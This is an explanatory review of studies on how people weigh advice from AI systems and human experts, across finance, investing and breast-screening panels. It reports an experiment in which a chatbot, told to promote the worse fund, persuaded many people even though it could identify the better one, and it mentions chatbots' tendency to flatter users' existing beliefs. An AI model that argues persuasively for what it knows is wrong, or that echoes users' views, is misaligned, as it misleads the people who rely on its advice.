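Strong models can misjudge their chances just as badly on very hard problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it settled only 10% of the problems. Choosing problems this way probably exaggerates the gap, because it favours problems the model was overconfident about. The model did tend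 to give higher estimates to the problems it went on to settle, so its ranking of the problems was more useful than the percentages themselves.

Yona and colleagues propose that a model's wording reflect how stable its answer is. "I am confident" would mean that the model would probably give the same answer again. Developers could do this without first solving the harder problem of making a model recognise its own errors. But a model can make the same mistake every time, so listeners would still need to know how often its stable answers are right.

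### Persuasive in either direction

An AI that argues well can influence people even when it is wrong. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people invested a fixed amount in each of six periods and chose between two virtual funds that tracked the same index. Fund A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, while Fund B took 6 units and 3%. The payout from a payment of x was therefore proportional to (x − 2) × 0.91 in Fund A and (x − 6) × 0.97 in Fund B. Fund A was better for payments up to 66 and Fund B for larger ones, whatever the market did.

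Of the participants who received no advice, 63.7% chose the better fund for their payment. Others consulted a GPT-5 mini chatbot that the researchers had instructed to promote one of the funds, or talked to human advisers who earned a commission if the participant picked a particular fund. The table gives the share who chose the better fund.

| Adviser | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
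|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, neutral description | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, described as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human, not a professional | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Human, professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

When the researchers asked the model neutrally which fund was better, it was right 99% of the time, so it could identify the better fund and still argue effectively for the worse one. Telling participants that the bank might profit from their choice made no measurable difference, though they did not know which fund the bank would profit from.

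People who did well alone were also vulnerable to bad advice. Among those whose payments made Fund B the better choice, 88% chose it without advice, but only about 48% did when a chatbot promoted Fund A. Some of them may have been right without advice only because they looked for the lower percentage fee. The chatbot clearly outdid the lay advisers. Its lead over professionals is less certain, because only 200 participants talked to a professional and the difference was not significant when the advisers promoted the worse fund.

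Participants sent about as many messages to human advisers as to the chatbot, so longer conversations do not explain the chatbot's advantage. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate the transcripts for persuasiveness without telling it which advisers were human. The chatbot averaged 6.2 out of 9 and the humans 4.7, and these ratings statistically accounted for much of the difference in success. Because the model was partly rating its own writing, this is weak evidence that its arguments were better.

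### Agreeing with the listener

Flattery may make an AI pleasant to consult but less useful as a check on mistakes. Zaino's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* describes research by Eric So, Andrew Lo and Jillian Ross on people with mistaken beliefs about money. A chatbot the researchers designed to challenge those beliefs produced a large and lasting change. An off-the-shelf chatbot did no better than a text box where people reflected on why they held the belief. Eric So attributes this partly to ordinary chatbots' tendency to reinforce what users already think. The comparison does not isolate the effect of flattery, though, because the researchers' chatbot was also meant to change people's minds.

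People sometimes prefer an adviser that disagrees with them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, showed 121 people eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a work presentation. They used a questionnaire about each person's values to build three AI advisers. When participants chose which one they would ask, 40% of choices went to the adviser that appealed to their values but recommended the option those values seemed to oppose. The adviser that appealed to their values and recommended the option those values favoured got 31%, and the one that recommended the favoured option for other reasons got 29%.

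An AI may therefore be able to recommend something people oppose and still keep their trust by appealing to what they care about. But the researchers inferred each participant's preferred option from the questionnaire, so some participants may have agreed with the recommendation they were assumed to oppose. The dilemmas also had no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether appeals to shared values help people tell good advice from bad.

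The preference faded when participants chose advisers for new tasks. They rejected all three advisers in 12% of choices when the AI would only give advice, 27% when it would draft a message and 38% when it would act on their behalf.

### Asking several AIs

A listener who doubts one AI can ask several. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if advisers are each right more often than not and make independent errors, the majority becomes more reliable as the panel grows. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) shows that a larger panel is also more likely to look divided. With 20 advisers that are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but each side will get at least two votes about 61% of the time.

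When each adviser is less than 80% accurate, a large enough panel is more likely to look divided than to have a correct majority. This is because, with K advisers of accuracy p, the chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly as (2√(p(1 − p)))^K, while the chance of near-unanimity shrinks roughly as p^K. The two rates are equal when p is 0.8, and below that the chance of near-unanimity shrinks faster. At an accuracy of 70%, a panel first becomes more likely to look divided than to have a correct majority with 14 advisers, and at 60% with six.

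Disagreement alone is therefore no sign that a panel has failed, but the margin matters. For independent, equally accurate advisers choosing between two options, the odds that the majority is right are (p ÷ (1 − p))^m, where m is its lead in votes. If five advisers are each right 70% of the time, this gives:

| Vote | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 5–0 | 98.6% |
| 4–1 | 92.7% |
| 3–2 | 70.0% |

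A 3–2 majority deserves no more trust than a single adviser. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports an experiment in which people's behaviour was broadly in line with this. In it, 260 people predicted strangers' incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether speed-daters would want to meet again, with advice from one, three or five AIs that were each 70% accurate. Advice from three AIs made people three or four percentage points more accurate than advice from one on incomes and dating, but not measurably more accurate on reoffending. Five AIs brought no further gain. When five AIs gave advice, it improved people's accuracy if the vote was 4–1, but not if it was 3–2.

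People followed unanimous panels of AI advisers more often than split ones, whether the advice was right or wrong. In the income task, when participants with three advisers initially disagreed with a majority that was right, they switched to its answer 90% of the time if the panel was unanimous and 46% if it was split. When the majority was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 21% of the time against a unanimous panel and 60% against a split one. Following unanimous panels still helped on average because they were usually right. The splits arose naturally, probably more often on harder cases, so dissent alone may not explain the difference. Tsuchiya and Baba also gave the AIs human names and faces in a test with another 88 people and found no measurable effect on accuracy or reliance.

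The formula fails when advisers make the same errors. Five independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time would all be wrong about 0.2% of the time, while five copies of one such adviser would all be wrong 30% of the time. In both cases, the listener would see a 5–0 vote. Models from different companies fall somewhere in between, since they often learn from similar data.

Even agreement between a single model's own verdicts can persuade people. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge, with advice from GPT-5.1, whether used cars were overpriced. Everyone saw the model's overall verdict, and half also saw its verdicts from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two partial verdicts agreed.

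When the partial verdicts agreed, showing them increased the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but cut the share of wrong advice they rejected from 37.5% to 25.0%. Showing them changed almost nothing when they disagreed. Written explanations also led people to follow more right advice, without measurably helping them reject wrong advice. Participants who saw both the partial verdicts and the explanations were right 66.9% of the time, compared with 61.8% for those who saw only the overall verdict, but accepting all the advice would have made them right 75% of the time.

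Participants had no reason to know how to interpret a conflict between photographs and specifications, which carried no information in this experiment but might be a useful warning in a real system. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the partial verdicts only when they conflict and telling people what the conflict implies about reliability, but the experiment did not test this.

### Which habits deserve trust

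Features of an AI's advice help people judge it only if they differ between right and wrong answers. It helps if the AI expresses less confidence, in numbers or words, when it is more likely to be wrong. Disagreement among advisers whose errors are largely independent also helps. Long explanations, persuasive arguments and agreement between outputs of the same model can all increase trust without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. The same is probably true of flattery, though the evidence is thinner.

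An emergency agency that keeps a record of its AI's answers can correct for overconfidence, but not for confidence that is the same for every answer. Before a crisis, the agency should check whether the AI is less confident in the cases it gets wrong.

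## Bank customers and investors who hear both an AI and a human expert

A banker can review an AI's advice before passing it on to a customer, who has no way to check the AI's record. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested what difference this review makes at one of Germany's largest savings banks. The bank was considering letting customers invest in personal loans, which can pay more than other fixed-income investments but lose money if the borrower defaults.

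The researchers trained a neural network on about a million past loans to predict defaults from seven facts, such as the size of the loan and the borrower's income and job. It was right 73% of the time on loans it had not seen before. Twenty-seven bankers each assessed ten loans, saw the AI's risk rating for each, and could revise their recommendations. Their recommendations on whether to invest matched the AI's 58% of the time before they saw the ratings and about 70% afterward. Their final recommendations were about as accurate as the AI's.

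Yang and colleagues picked ten loans to offer customers. For each loan, they used the AI's recommendation and the one that bankers most often gave after seeing the AI's rating. Each set of advice was right on seven loans. The bankers' advice differed from the AI's on two, correcting one mistake and introducing another. A customer who dealt with a single banker might have received slightly worse advice, because the most common answer excludes individual bankers' lapses.

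In autumn 2021, research assistants recruited 137 customers at two branches. For each loan, customers had €100 to invest or keep. They first decided alone, then saw the advice and decided again. Some, chosen by lottery, received a payment based on one of their decisions. One group learned that the advice came from an AI. A second group learned that it came from a bank manager who had worked with the AI and had the final say. A third group saw the same advice as the second but was told only about the manager.

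On the four loans where the AI and the bankers gave identical advice, customers followed it 79.2% of the time when a banker was involved and 68.3% when it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, after allowing for differences between loans and customers, the gap was 15.5 percentage points (plus or minus about 9). It was 21 points on the riskier loans and 9 on the safer ones, though the 9-point gap could be due to chance. Customers who knew about both the banker and the AI followed the advice about 5 points less often than those who heard only about the banker, but that difference could also be due to chance.

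Yang and colleagues estimate that customers' final payoffs were 45% higher when a banker was involved. They based this estimate on the logarithms of payoffs, which give total losses very heavy weight. If every decision left the customer with either €100 or nothing, avoiding eight more total losses per 100 decisions would be enough to produce the 45% figure, although the average payoff would rise by only €8. Customers gained because they followed mostly good advice more often, not because the bankers improved it.

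The wording of the descriptions may explain part of the effect. Customers in the banker groups also read that the banker's commission gave no reason to mislead them, while the AI's description included no similar assurance. In an online follow-up experiment, two groups received identical advice with similar descriptions and the same stated accuracy of 70%. Participants followed the advice 71% of the time when a banker was involved and 65% of the time when one wasn't, a gap that was statistically clear only after adjusting for other differences.

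The online participants had expected bankers to be less than 70% accurate, so they probably weren't following the banker for accuracy. Yang and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to "emotional trust", the comfort of relying on a person, especially among people unsure of their own decisions. But allowing for emotional trust reduced the estimated effect only from 7.1 to 5.9 points, so most of it remains unexplained.

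### What an endorsement is worth

A person's endorsement makes an AI's advice more credible only if that person is more likely to approve right advice than wrong advice. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time. If a banker approves 90% of its right recommendations and 60% of its wrong ones, the approved advice will be right 78% of the time. If the banker approves 90% of both, the figure stays at 70%. In the savings-bank experiment, the bankers' usual advice agreed with the AI's on eight loans, and six of those recommendations (75%) were right, but eight loans are far too few to show that bankers could spot the AI's mistakes.

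People who review an AI's work may also go easier on it than on a colleague's. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, and told them that either a person or an AI had assigned it. The more than 1,300 teachers in the experiment were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh score if they believed it came from an AI, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*.

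The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems. If reviewers let errors through, their approval could make bad advice more persuasive. A minister who hears that an expert has approved a model's forecast should ask how often that expert rejects forecasts and how often those rejections are right.

### What using an AI does to the expert's standing

AI advice was more persuasive when a banker was involved, but involving an AI can make an expert's advice less persuasive. *Man vs. Machine* (Stradi and Verdickt, 2024) reports four experiments with 3,600 Americans. In the largest, 1,800 people with investment experience estimated the American stock market's return over the next year. Each person then saw a 5% forecast from Goldman Sachs analysts, from Goldman Sachs analysts using AI tools, or from "an advanced AI model".

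On average, investors closed about half the gap between their own expectation and the forecast, but they closed less of it when the analysts had used AI. They also found the AI model's forecast less credible than the analysts', though this comparison is harder to interpret because the description of the AI didn't mention Goldman Sachs. Replacing the unnamed model with ChatGPT did not help. Investors who knew more about AI responded more to the analysts who used it.

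The method's name seemed to matter too. In another of the experiments, investors appeared to prefer forecasts from "ordinary least squares", a standard statistical technique, to those from a "best linear unbiased estimator", which is the same thing under textbook assumptions.

Investors may be marking analysts down for using AI tools that improve their forecasts. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, built an AI that beat most human analysts at forecasting the prices of individual stocks. Its advantage shrank as analysts gained AI tools and new kinds of data. Analysts remained competitive where forecasts depended on institutional knowledge, such as the nature of a company's intangible assets.

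An AI can also affect an expert's standing by catching the expert's mistakes. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played students planning their courses with a human adviser. In some versions, the student picked an invalid course and the adviser missed it at first. Then either the adviser found the problem in a rule book, the adviser asked an AI to check, or an AI monitoring the conversation flagged it. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule. The table shows how willing participants were to use the adviser again, on a scale from 1 to 7.

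| | Adviser made no mistake | Adviser missed the problem at first |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6.36 | 4.39 |
| Adviser asked the AI to check | 6.10 | 4.89 |
| AI monitored automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 |

Mistakes clearly damaged trust in the adviser. The damage looked smaller when an AI was involved, but the differences between the three drops in trust could be due to chance. The study was too small to detect modest differences or to rule out a slight penalty for using AI, like the one Stradi and Verdickt found.

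Participants did not trust the AI more after it caught the mistake. They encountered it only once and never saw it fail, so they had little evidence of how reliable it was. But the adviser lost standing even though the final schedule was correct, which gives experts a reason to consult an AI before the client arrives and not mention it.

### When the algorithm says buy and the analysts say sell

In all these experiments, the client received a single final recommendation. Pal, Chua and Banerjee (2025), in *When algorithms and human experts contradict, whom do users follow?*, instead asked 804 people interested in investing to imagine a website with conflicting advice about a stock. Half saw an algorithm recommend buying and a group of analysts recommend selling, and the other half saw the reverse. Participants rated their intention to follow each source from 1 to 7. The averages were 3.98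 for the algorithm and 3.73 for the analysts, a small difference.

Attitudes towards each source were the best predictor of the intention to follow it, and willingness to take risks also mattered.

| Participants | Intention to follow the algorithm | Intention to follow the analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable attitude to that source | 4.71 | 4.42 |
| Unfavourable attitude to that source | 2.98 | 2.99 |
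| More willing to take risks | 4.39 | 4.17 |
| Less willing to take risks | 3.57 | 3.28 |

People who liked algorithms were no less willing to follow one if they also respected human experts. The intention to follow the algorithm was strongest, at 4.80, among people who viewed both favourably. Among people who liked algorithms, those with a greater taste for risk had a stronger intention to follow the algorithm (4.98 against 4.24). This was not true among people who disliked algorithms (2.74 against 3.09).

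Participants rated their intentions in an imagined situation and did not have to choose between the sources. Those more willing to follow the algorithm also tended to be more willing to follow the analysts (a correlation of 0.37), although nobody can act on both advice to buy a stock and advice to sell it. The ratings must therefore partly reflect a general readiness to act on advice. The link between attitudes and intentions is also less informative than it looks, because participants rated their intentions and then said whether relying on such recommendations was "a good idea", which is nearly the same question.

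### Advisers who allow for the client's AI

A human adviser may expect a client to get a second opinion from a chatbot, and can often predict that opinion by asking the same chatbot. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models what such an adviser should say. In the model, the adviser wants the client's decision to match a particular target but doesn't know whether the client will consult the AI. The client decides by taking a weighted average of their own view and any advice they have heard.

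Suppose an adviser thinks a client should hold 40% of their savings in shares. The client leans towards 50%, the AI will suggest 60%, and the client weighs all three opinions equally.

| Adviser recommends | Client who doesn't consult the AI chooses | Client who consults the AI chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (the adviser's real view) | 45% | 50% |
| 30% | 40% | 47% |
| 24% | 37% | 45% |
| 10% | 30% | 40% |

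To get the client to 40%, the adviser should say 30% if the client won't consult the AI and 10% if the client will. If the chances are even, the recommendation that minimises the average squared miss is about 24%. The adviser goes down to 30% to offset the client's own view, and the remaining 6 points are there to offset the AI. In general, that second adjustment is

adjustment = (target − AI's advice) × pt ÷ (w × ((1 − p)(1 + t)² + p))

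Here p is the chance that the client consults the AI, and w is the weight the client gives the adviser when not consulting the AI. When the client does consult the AI, t is the weight the client gives it divided by the combined weight on the adviser and the client's own view. All three are 0.5 in the example.

The more likely the client is to consult the AI, the more the adviser should exaggerate. The adviser should exaggerate most when the client trusts the AI moderately. If the client hardly trusts it, the adviser has little to offset. If the client trusts it almost completely, exaggerating will have little effect when the client consults the AI and will mislead the client otherwise. When the client is equally likely to consult the AI or not, the exaggeration peaks if the client gives the AI's advice about 59% of the weight.

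The adviser's best compromise still misses the target by about 3 points if the client doesn't consult the AI and 5 if the client does. This error disappears if the adviser knows whether the client will consult the AI. The adviser could ask the client, then explain what is wrong with the AI's suggestion instead of exaggerating.

In the example, saying 24% brings the client closer to 40% than an honest answer would, whether or not the client consults the AI. This helps the client only if 40% is right. If the AI's 60% is right, the exaggeration makes the client's decision worse. The calculation would be the same if the adviser were aiming for whatever earned their employer the most. A client who trusts the adviser completely would end up with 24% in shares, which even the adviser thinks is too little. The model assumes that clients take advice at face value, so it leaves out what happens when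 they begin to suspect exaggeration.

Liu and Sinchaisri tried a crude version of the strategy on 69 people in an online game run as a university course assignment. Players acted as city managers and forecast quantities such as applications to a grant programme, with advice that appeared to come from the city's AI and from a personal AI. In some rounds the city AI's advice was off by the same amount as the personal AI's but in the opposite direction, so the average of the two was exactly right.

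Players' final forecasts were off by 24.9 on average in those rounds, compared with 30.3 when the city AI's advice was unadjusted, though the difference could be due to chance. The errors did not fully cancel because players also relied on their own first forecasts, to which they had given about a third of the weight in earlier rounds with both AIs. The researchers also set the advice using the true answers, which a real adviser would not know.

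In other rounds, players had to type a code to see the personal AI's advice. When they had ten seconds to type ten characters, they tried in 43% of rounds and succeeded in 30%. With eight seconds, they tried about as often but succeeded in only 20%. In an emergency, an adviser may know that a minister meant to consult an AI but not whether the minister managed to.

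## Breast-screening panels with an AI as one of the readers

The bank customers and investors who heard from both an AI and an expert were laypeople. In breast screening, experts have to decide whether to believe a colleague or an AI, and a biopsy can later show which was right.

Sweden, Britain and Germany all use double reading, in which two people examine each mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts). At Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm, both are radiologists and neither sees the other's verdict. If both consider the images normal, the woman gets the all-clear. If either sees something suspicious, a panel of two radiologists discusses the images and decides whether to recall her for further tests. The panel is whichever radiologists are available, so they may not have read the images before. German panels always include both initial readers and a head radiologist, according to *Nationwide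 real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

From April 2021 to June 2022, the Stockholm hospital added a commercial AI, Insight MMG, as a third reader. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of this trial, ScreenTrustCAD, which covered 55,581 women. The AI scored how abnormal each examination looked and flagged those above a threshold the researchers had set in advance. The radiologists did not see its output while reading the images. A flag from any of the three readers sent the images to the panel, which could see the AI's score and its outline of any suspicious area. The AI's maker, Lunit, paid some of the trial's costs.

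All three readers assessed almost every examination, so the researchers could work out which women each combination of readers would have sent to the panel, and what happened to those women.

| Initial readers | Women flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The AI only | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
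| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

If the AI had replaced one of the two radiologists, screening would have found 11 more cancers with 73 fewer recalls. As the sole initial reader, the AI would have found almost as many cancers as two radiologists, with about half the recalls. But it could not have run the screening alone, because the human panel dismissed 2,301 of its 3,162 flags.

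### Whose flags the panel acted on

*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, a follow-up by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, covers 54,991 of the women and shows how the panel responded to flags from different readers. The last column of the table gives the positive predictive value of a recall, which is the share of recalled women who turned out to have cancer.

| Who flagged the images | Women flagged | Recalled | Cancers found | Recalled women with cancer |
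|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% |
| The AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% |
| The AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34% |

The panel was three times as likely to recall a woman when the only reader to flag her images was a radiologist as when it was the AI. But the women recalled on the AI's flag alone were more than six times as likely to have cancer as those recalled on a single radiologist's flag. When two of the three readers had flagged the images, the panel also recalled more women if both were radiologists, although cancer was ten times as common among those it recalled when one of the two was the AI.

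Each comparison has the same number of readers for and against, so this difference evidently arose because the panel gave a radiologist's opinion more weight than the AI's. Dembrower and colleagues suggest that when only the AI had flagged an image, panels were "nudged towards a negative decision" because they knew two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious. The AI's outline was in the right place for all 19 cancers that it alone had flagged.

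These figures do not prove that the panel held the AI's flags to a stricter standard. Most of those flags may have been patches that any radiologist could dismiss at a glance, and a few may have been tumours that became obvious once the AI had outlined them. A panel that applied the same standard to every reader's flags would then recall few of the women and find cancer in many of those it recalled. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the researchers also acknowledge the AI may respond to signs that are less obvious to a radiologist. In that case, the panel may have recalled few women because it could not see what the AI had detected, not because it distrusted the AI.

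About 15% of all women recalled after ordinary double reading had cancer. The 22% for the AI's flags is not far from that, but the 3.4% and 2.5% for the radiologists' flags are much lower. When the AI had flagged nothing, the panel recalled 623 women because one or two radiologists had flagged them, and found 18 cancers. The panel may therefore have erred less in doubting the AI's flags than in disregarding the AI when it found nothing. The 18 cancers the AI missed are also a good reason to keep the radiologists.

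The panel did not recall 1,800 women whom only the AI had flagged. The trial gave further tests only to recalled women, so the researchers can learn how many cancers the panel missed only from these 1,800 women's later health. They planned a follow-up to look for cancers that appeared later. If the panel had recalled these women as readily as those flagged by one radiologist, it would have made about 180 more recalls and, at the 3.4% rate, found about six more cancers.

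### British panels and the latest trials

A British study had the long follow-up that the Stockholm trial lacked. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London screening centres. They replaced the second reader's decision with that of an AI made by Google, where some of the researchers worked. Then 22 readers, working in pairs as a panel would, settled the cases that needed a decision, both for the pairs that included the AI and for the original human pairs. Medical records showed which women had cancer at the time or received a diagnosis within about 39 months.

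Cancers that doctors had not found at the original screening were the best test of what the AI could add. The table shows the share of these cancers that each pair of readers flagged, and the share still flagged after the panel's decision.

| | Two human readers | One human reader and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that appeared before the next screening: flagged | 15.4% | 32.4% |
| Still recalled after the panel | 5.9% | 8.8% |
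| Cancers found at the next screening: flagged | 12.8% | 34.0% |
| Still recalled after the panel | 5.5% | 8.1% |

The panels removed most of the AI's advantage. Over all cancers and all healthy women, the two arrangements ended up about equally accurate.

The panels overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. They also overruled 2,307 of its 3,124 mistaken recalls, sparing about 25 women an unnecessary recall for every cancer they dismissed. Experts had recorded the location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of those cases the AI had marked the wrong place. A panel that saw healthy tissue in the marked area had good grounds for rejecting the AI's recommendation, even though the woman had cancer or would develop it.

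In a survey afterwards, 15 of 21 readers said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options. Twelve considered it unreliable when a woman had earlier mammograms. Radiologists use these to check whether something has changed, but this AI did not analyse them. Earlier images were available for 75% of the 93 women, compared with about half of all the cases that panels considered in the AI arrangement. The readers' doubts were therefore at least partly about a real gap in the AI's information. Warren and colleagues suggest telling readers how the AI's past recommendations turned out, to help them learn when to believe it.

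Panels using an AI in live screening have behaved much like the one in Stockholm. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), an AI's extra read sent 1,345 more cases to senior readers, who recalled 55 of the women (4.1%) and found 11 cancers (20% of those recalled). The centre usually found cancer in 21.9% of the women it recalled, so there is no sign that the readers demanded more evidence for the AI's cases than they usually did. They dismissed more than half of the extra cases after looking at earlier mammograms.

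The best evidence on how AI affects patients comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of almost 106,000 women. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published its final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The AI scored each mammogram to determine whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them (Lund University), so it was not an independent reader.

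In the two years after screening, 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group developed a cancer that screening had not caught, compared with 1.76 in the group with ordinary double reading, according to HealthDay (2026). That is roughly 82 women against 93. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial set out to show only that AI support was no worse. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with the AI and 73.8% without it, and false alarms were equally common. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* notes that the trial used one AI and one type of mammography machine, and that most of the radiologists were experienced. The trial also cannot show how much of the effect came from the AI's marks and how much from its choice of who got a second reader.

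A much larger British trial is now testing whether software can replace the second reader. It will enrol 700,000 women at 30 sites, according to *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026).

### Collecting the judgments separately

In Stockholm the initial readings were independent, but the panel knew who had flagged what. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose keeping all the judgments separate. In their "hybrid confirmation tree", a person and an AI judge a case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

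Berger and colleagues compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and makes the final choice. They used 10 datasets from earlier experiments, with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. Some were doctors who judged skin lesions or growths in the bowel, and the skin-lesion group included some of the dermatologists tested by Vodrahalli and colleagues. Others judged whether videos, news headlines and hotel reviews were genuine, whether beer and book reviews were favourable, and whether offenders would be arrested again.

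Berger and colleagues reconstructed the tree's decisions by combining the AI's answers with those of every possible pair of people who had worked without the AI's advice. Nobody used the tree in the experiments themselves. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all 10 datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points. In four of the datasets taken alone, the gain could have been due to chance.

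The two methods differ only when the person and the AI disagree, which happened in about a third of cases.

| | People who saw the AI's advice | Independent tie-breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Sided with the AI when it was right | 34% | 71% |
| Rejected the AI's answer when it was wrong | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answers, whether the AI was right or wrong. A tie-breaker has no earlier answer to defend, and needs to be good at the task but not at judging the AI. Keeping one's own answer is a good defence against bad advice, but the AI was right in about 62% of the disagreements, so people lost more by rejecting good advice than they saved by rejecting bad. (In some datasets, different people had worked with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues had to infer how often people changed their minds.)

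Their formulas show how these rates affect accuracy. Let h be the chance that a person is right and a the chance that the AI is right, and assume that everyone's errors are independent. Then

accuracy of the tree = h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the person is right and the tie-breaker agrees, and where only the AI is right and the tie-breaker agrees. For a person who sees the advice, the formula is

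accuracy with advice = h × a + h × (1 − a) × r + (1 − h) × a × t

Of the advice that contradicts the person's own judgment, r is the share of wrong advice the person rejects, and t is the share of correct advice the person accepts. Suppose people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, and that people respond to advice as they did in the experiments, where r was 0.80 and t was 0.34.

| | Tree | Person with advice |
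|---|---|---|
| Person and AI both right | 0.560 | 0.560 |
| Only the person right, and that answer prevails | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Only the AI right, and its answer prevails | 0.168 | 0.082 |
| Total accuracy | 0.826 | 0.754 |

Advice raises the person's accuracy above the 0.7 they would reach alone, but not to the AI's 0.8. To match the tree, people would have to accept about 64% of correct contrary advice, nearly twice as much as they did, while still rejecting 80% of the wrong advice.

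Simply telling people to trust the AI more would not achieve this, because they would also accept more of its wrong answers. In the standard statistical model of discrimination that Berger and colleagues use, someone with the ability implied by the 34% and 80% figures could reach an accuracy of at most about 0.804, and only by accepting nearly everything the AI recommended.

The tree is equivalent to a majority vote between two people and the AI, except that it consults the second person only when that vote could matter. Its estimated accuracy of 0.826 is optimistic because the formula assumes that tie-breakers are right 70% of the time, whether or not the AI is right. Real tie-breakers were right in 71% of disagreements where the AI was right but only 47% where it was wrong, since people and AIs tend to find the same cases hard. Using these rates lowers the tree's accuracy to about 0.796,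 which is no better than the AI alone but still well above the 0.754 for people with AI advice. An organisation that wants a person to approve every decision would therefore lose much less accuracy with the tree than with the usual arrangement.

On breast-screening panels, this kind of independence might have drawbacks. A radiologist who did not know who had flagged an image could not favour colleagues over the AI, but would also not see the AI's outline, which might reveal a tumour that people had overlooked or show that the AI had reacted to healthy tissue. A majority vote also treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, which few doctors or patients would accept.

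### When a second opinion is worth the wait

When the AI was wrong, the tree was right about 12 percentage points less often than people who had seen the AI's advice, and 17 points less often than people working alone. At the rates Berger and colleagues observed, the AI must be right in more than about 47% of disagreements for the tree to do better than giving people the advice. An AI that easily exceeds that rate on routine cases might fall below it in a crisis.

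The tree also does poorly when people are close to guessing. Participants spotted fake hotel reviews only 51% of the time, compared with 87% for the AI. The formula puts the tree's accuracy on that task at about 70%, far below the 87% people would get by accepting every answer from the AI. Even with people who are right 70% of the time, the tree beats the AI alone only if the AI is less than about 84% accurate. When people saw an explanation with the AI's advice, the tree won 11 of 16 comparisons, roughly tied two and lost three, all of them on hotel reviews.

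Accuracy depends heavily on who breaks the tie. Among people who did badly on their own, the tree was 17 points more accurate than AI advice when the tie-breaker was one of the best performers, but 1 point less accurate when the tie-breaker was one of the worst. Even the best performers gained 5.6 points from a tie-breaker as good as themselves. Berger and colleagues therefore suggest that junior staff make the initial judgments and senior experts break the ties.

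The tree needed an expert tie-breaker in 20% of cases when experienced endoscopists judged growths in the bowel, and in 49% when people judged hotel reviews. Screening services face a similar trade-off. Warren and colleagues found that using the AI as second reader cut the number of initial human readings by 46%, but raised the number of cases panels had to settle from 3,449 to 5,283. They estimate that total reading time would still fall by 36% to 44% if a panel decision takes five times as long as a single reading. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), a companion study with more screening centres, puts the saving at 32%.

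When Google's AI ran alongside live screening at 12 British sites, its reading was ready a median of 17.7 minutes after the scan, while the first human reading took more than two days (Xi and Golden, 2026, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*). A radiologist needs only about a minute to read a mammogram, so nearly all of that delay is the wait for someone to become free. Screening can wait for a second opinion, but an emergency often can't. An emergency team that looks for a tie-breaker only after a disagreement will lose time on the cases that are hardest to decide.

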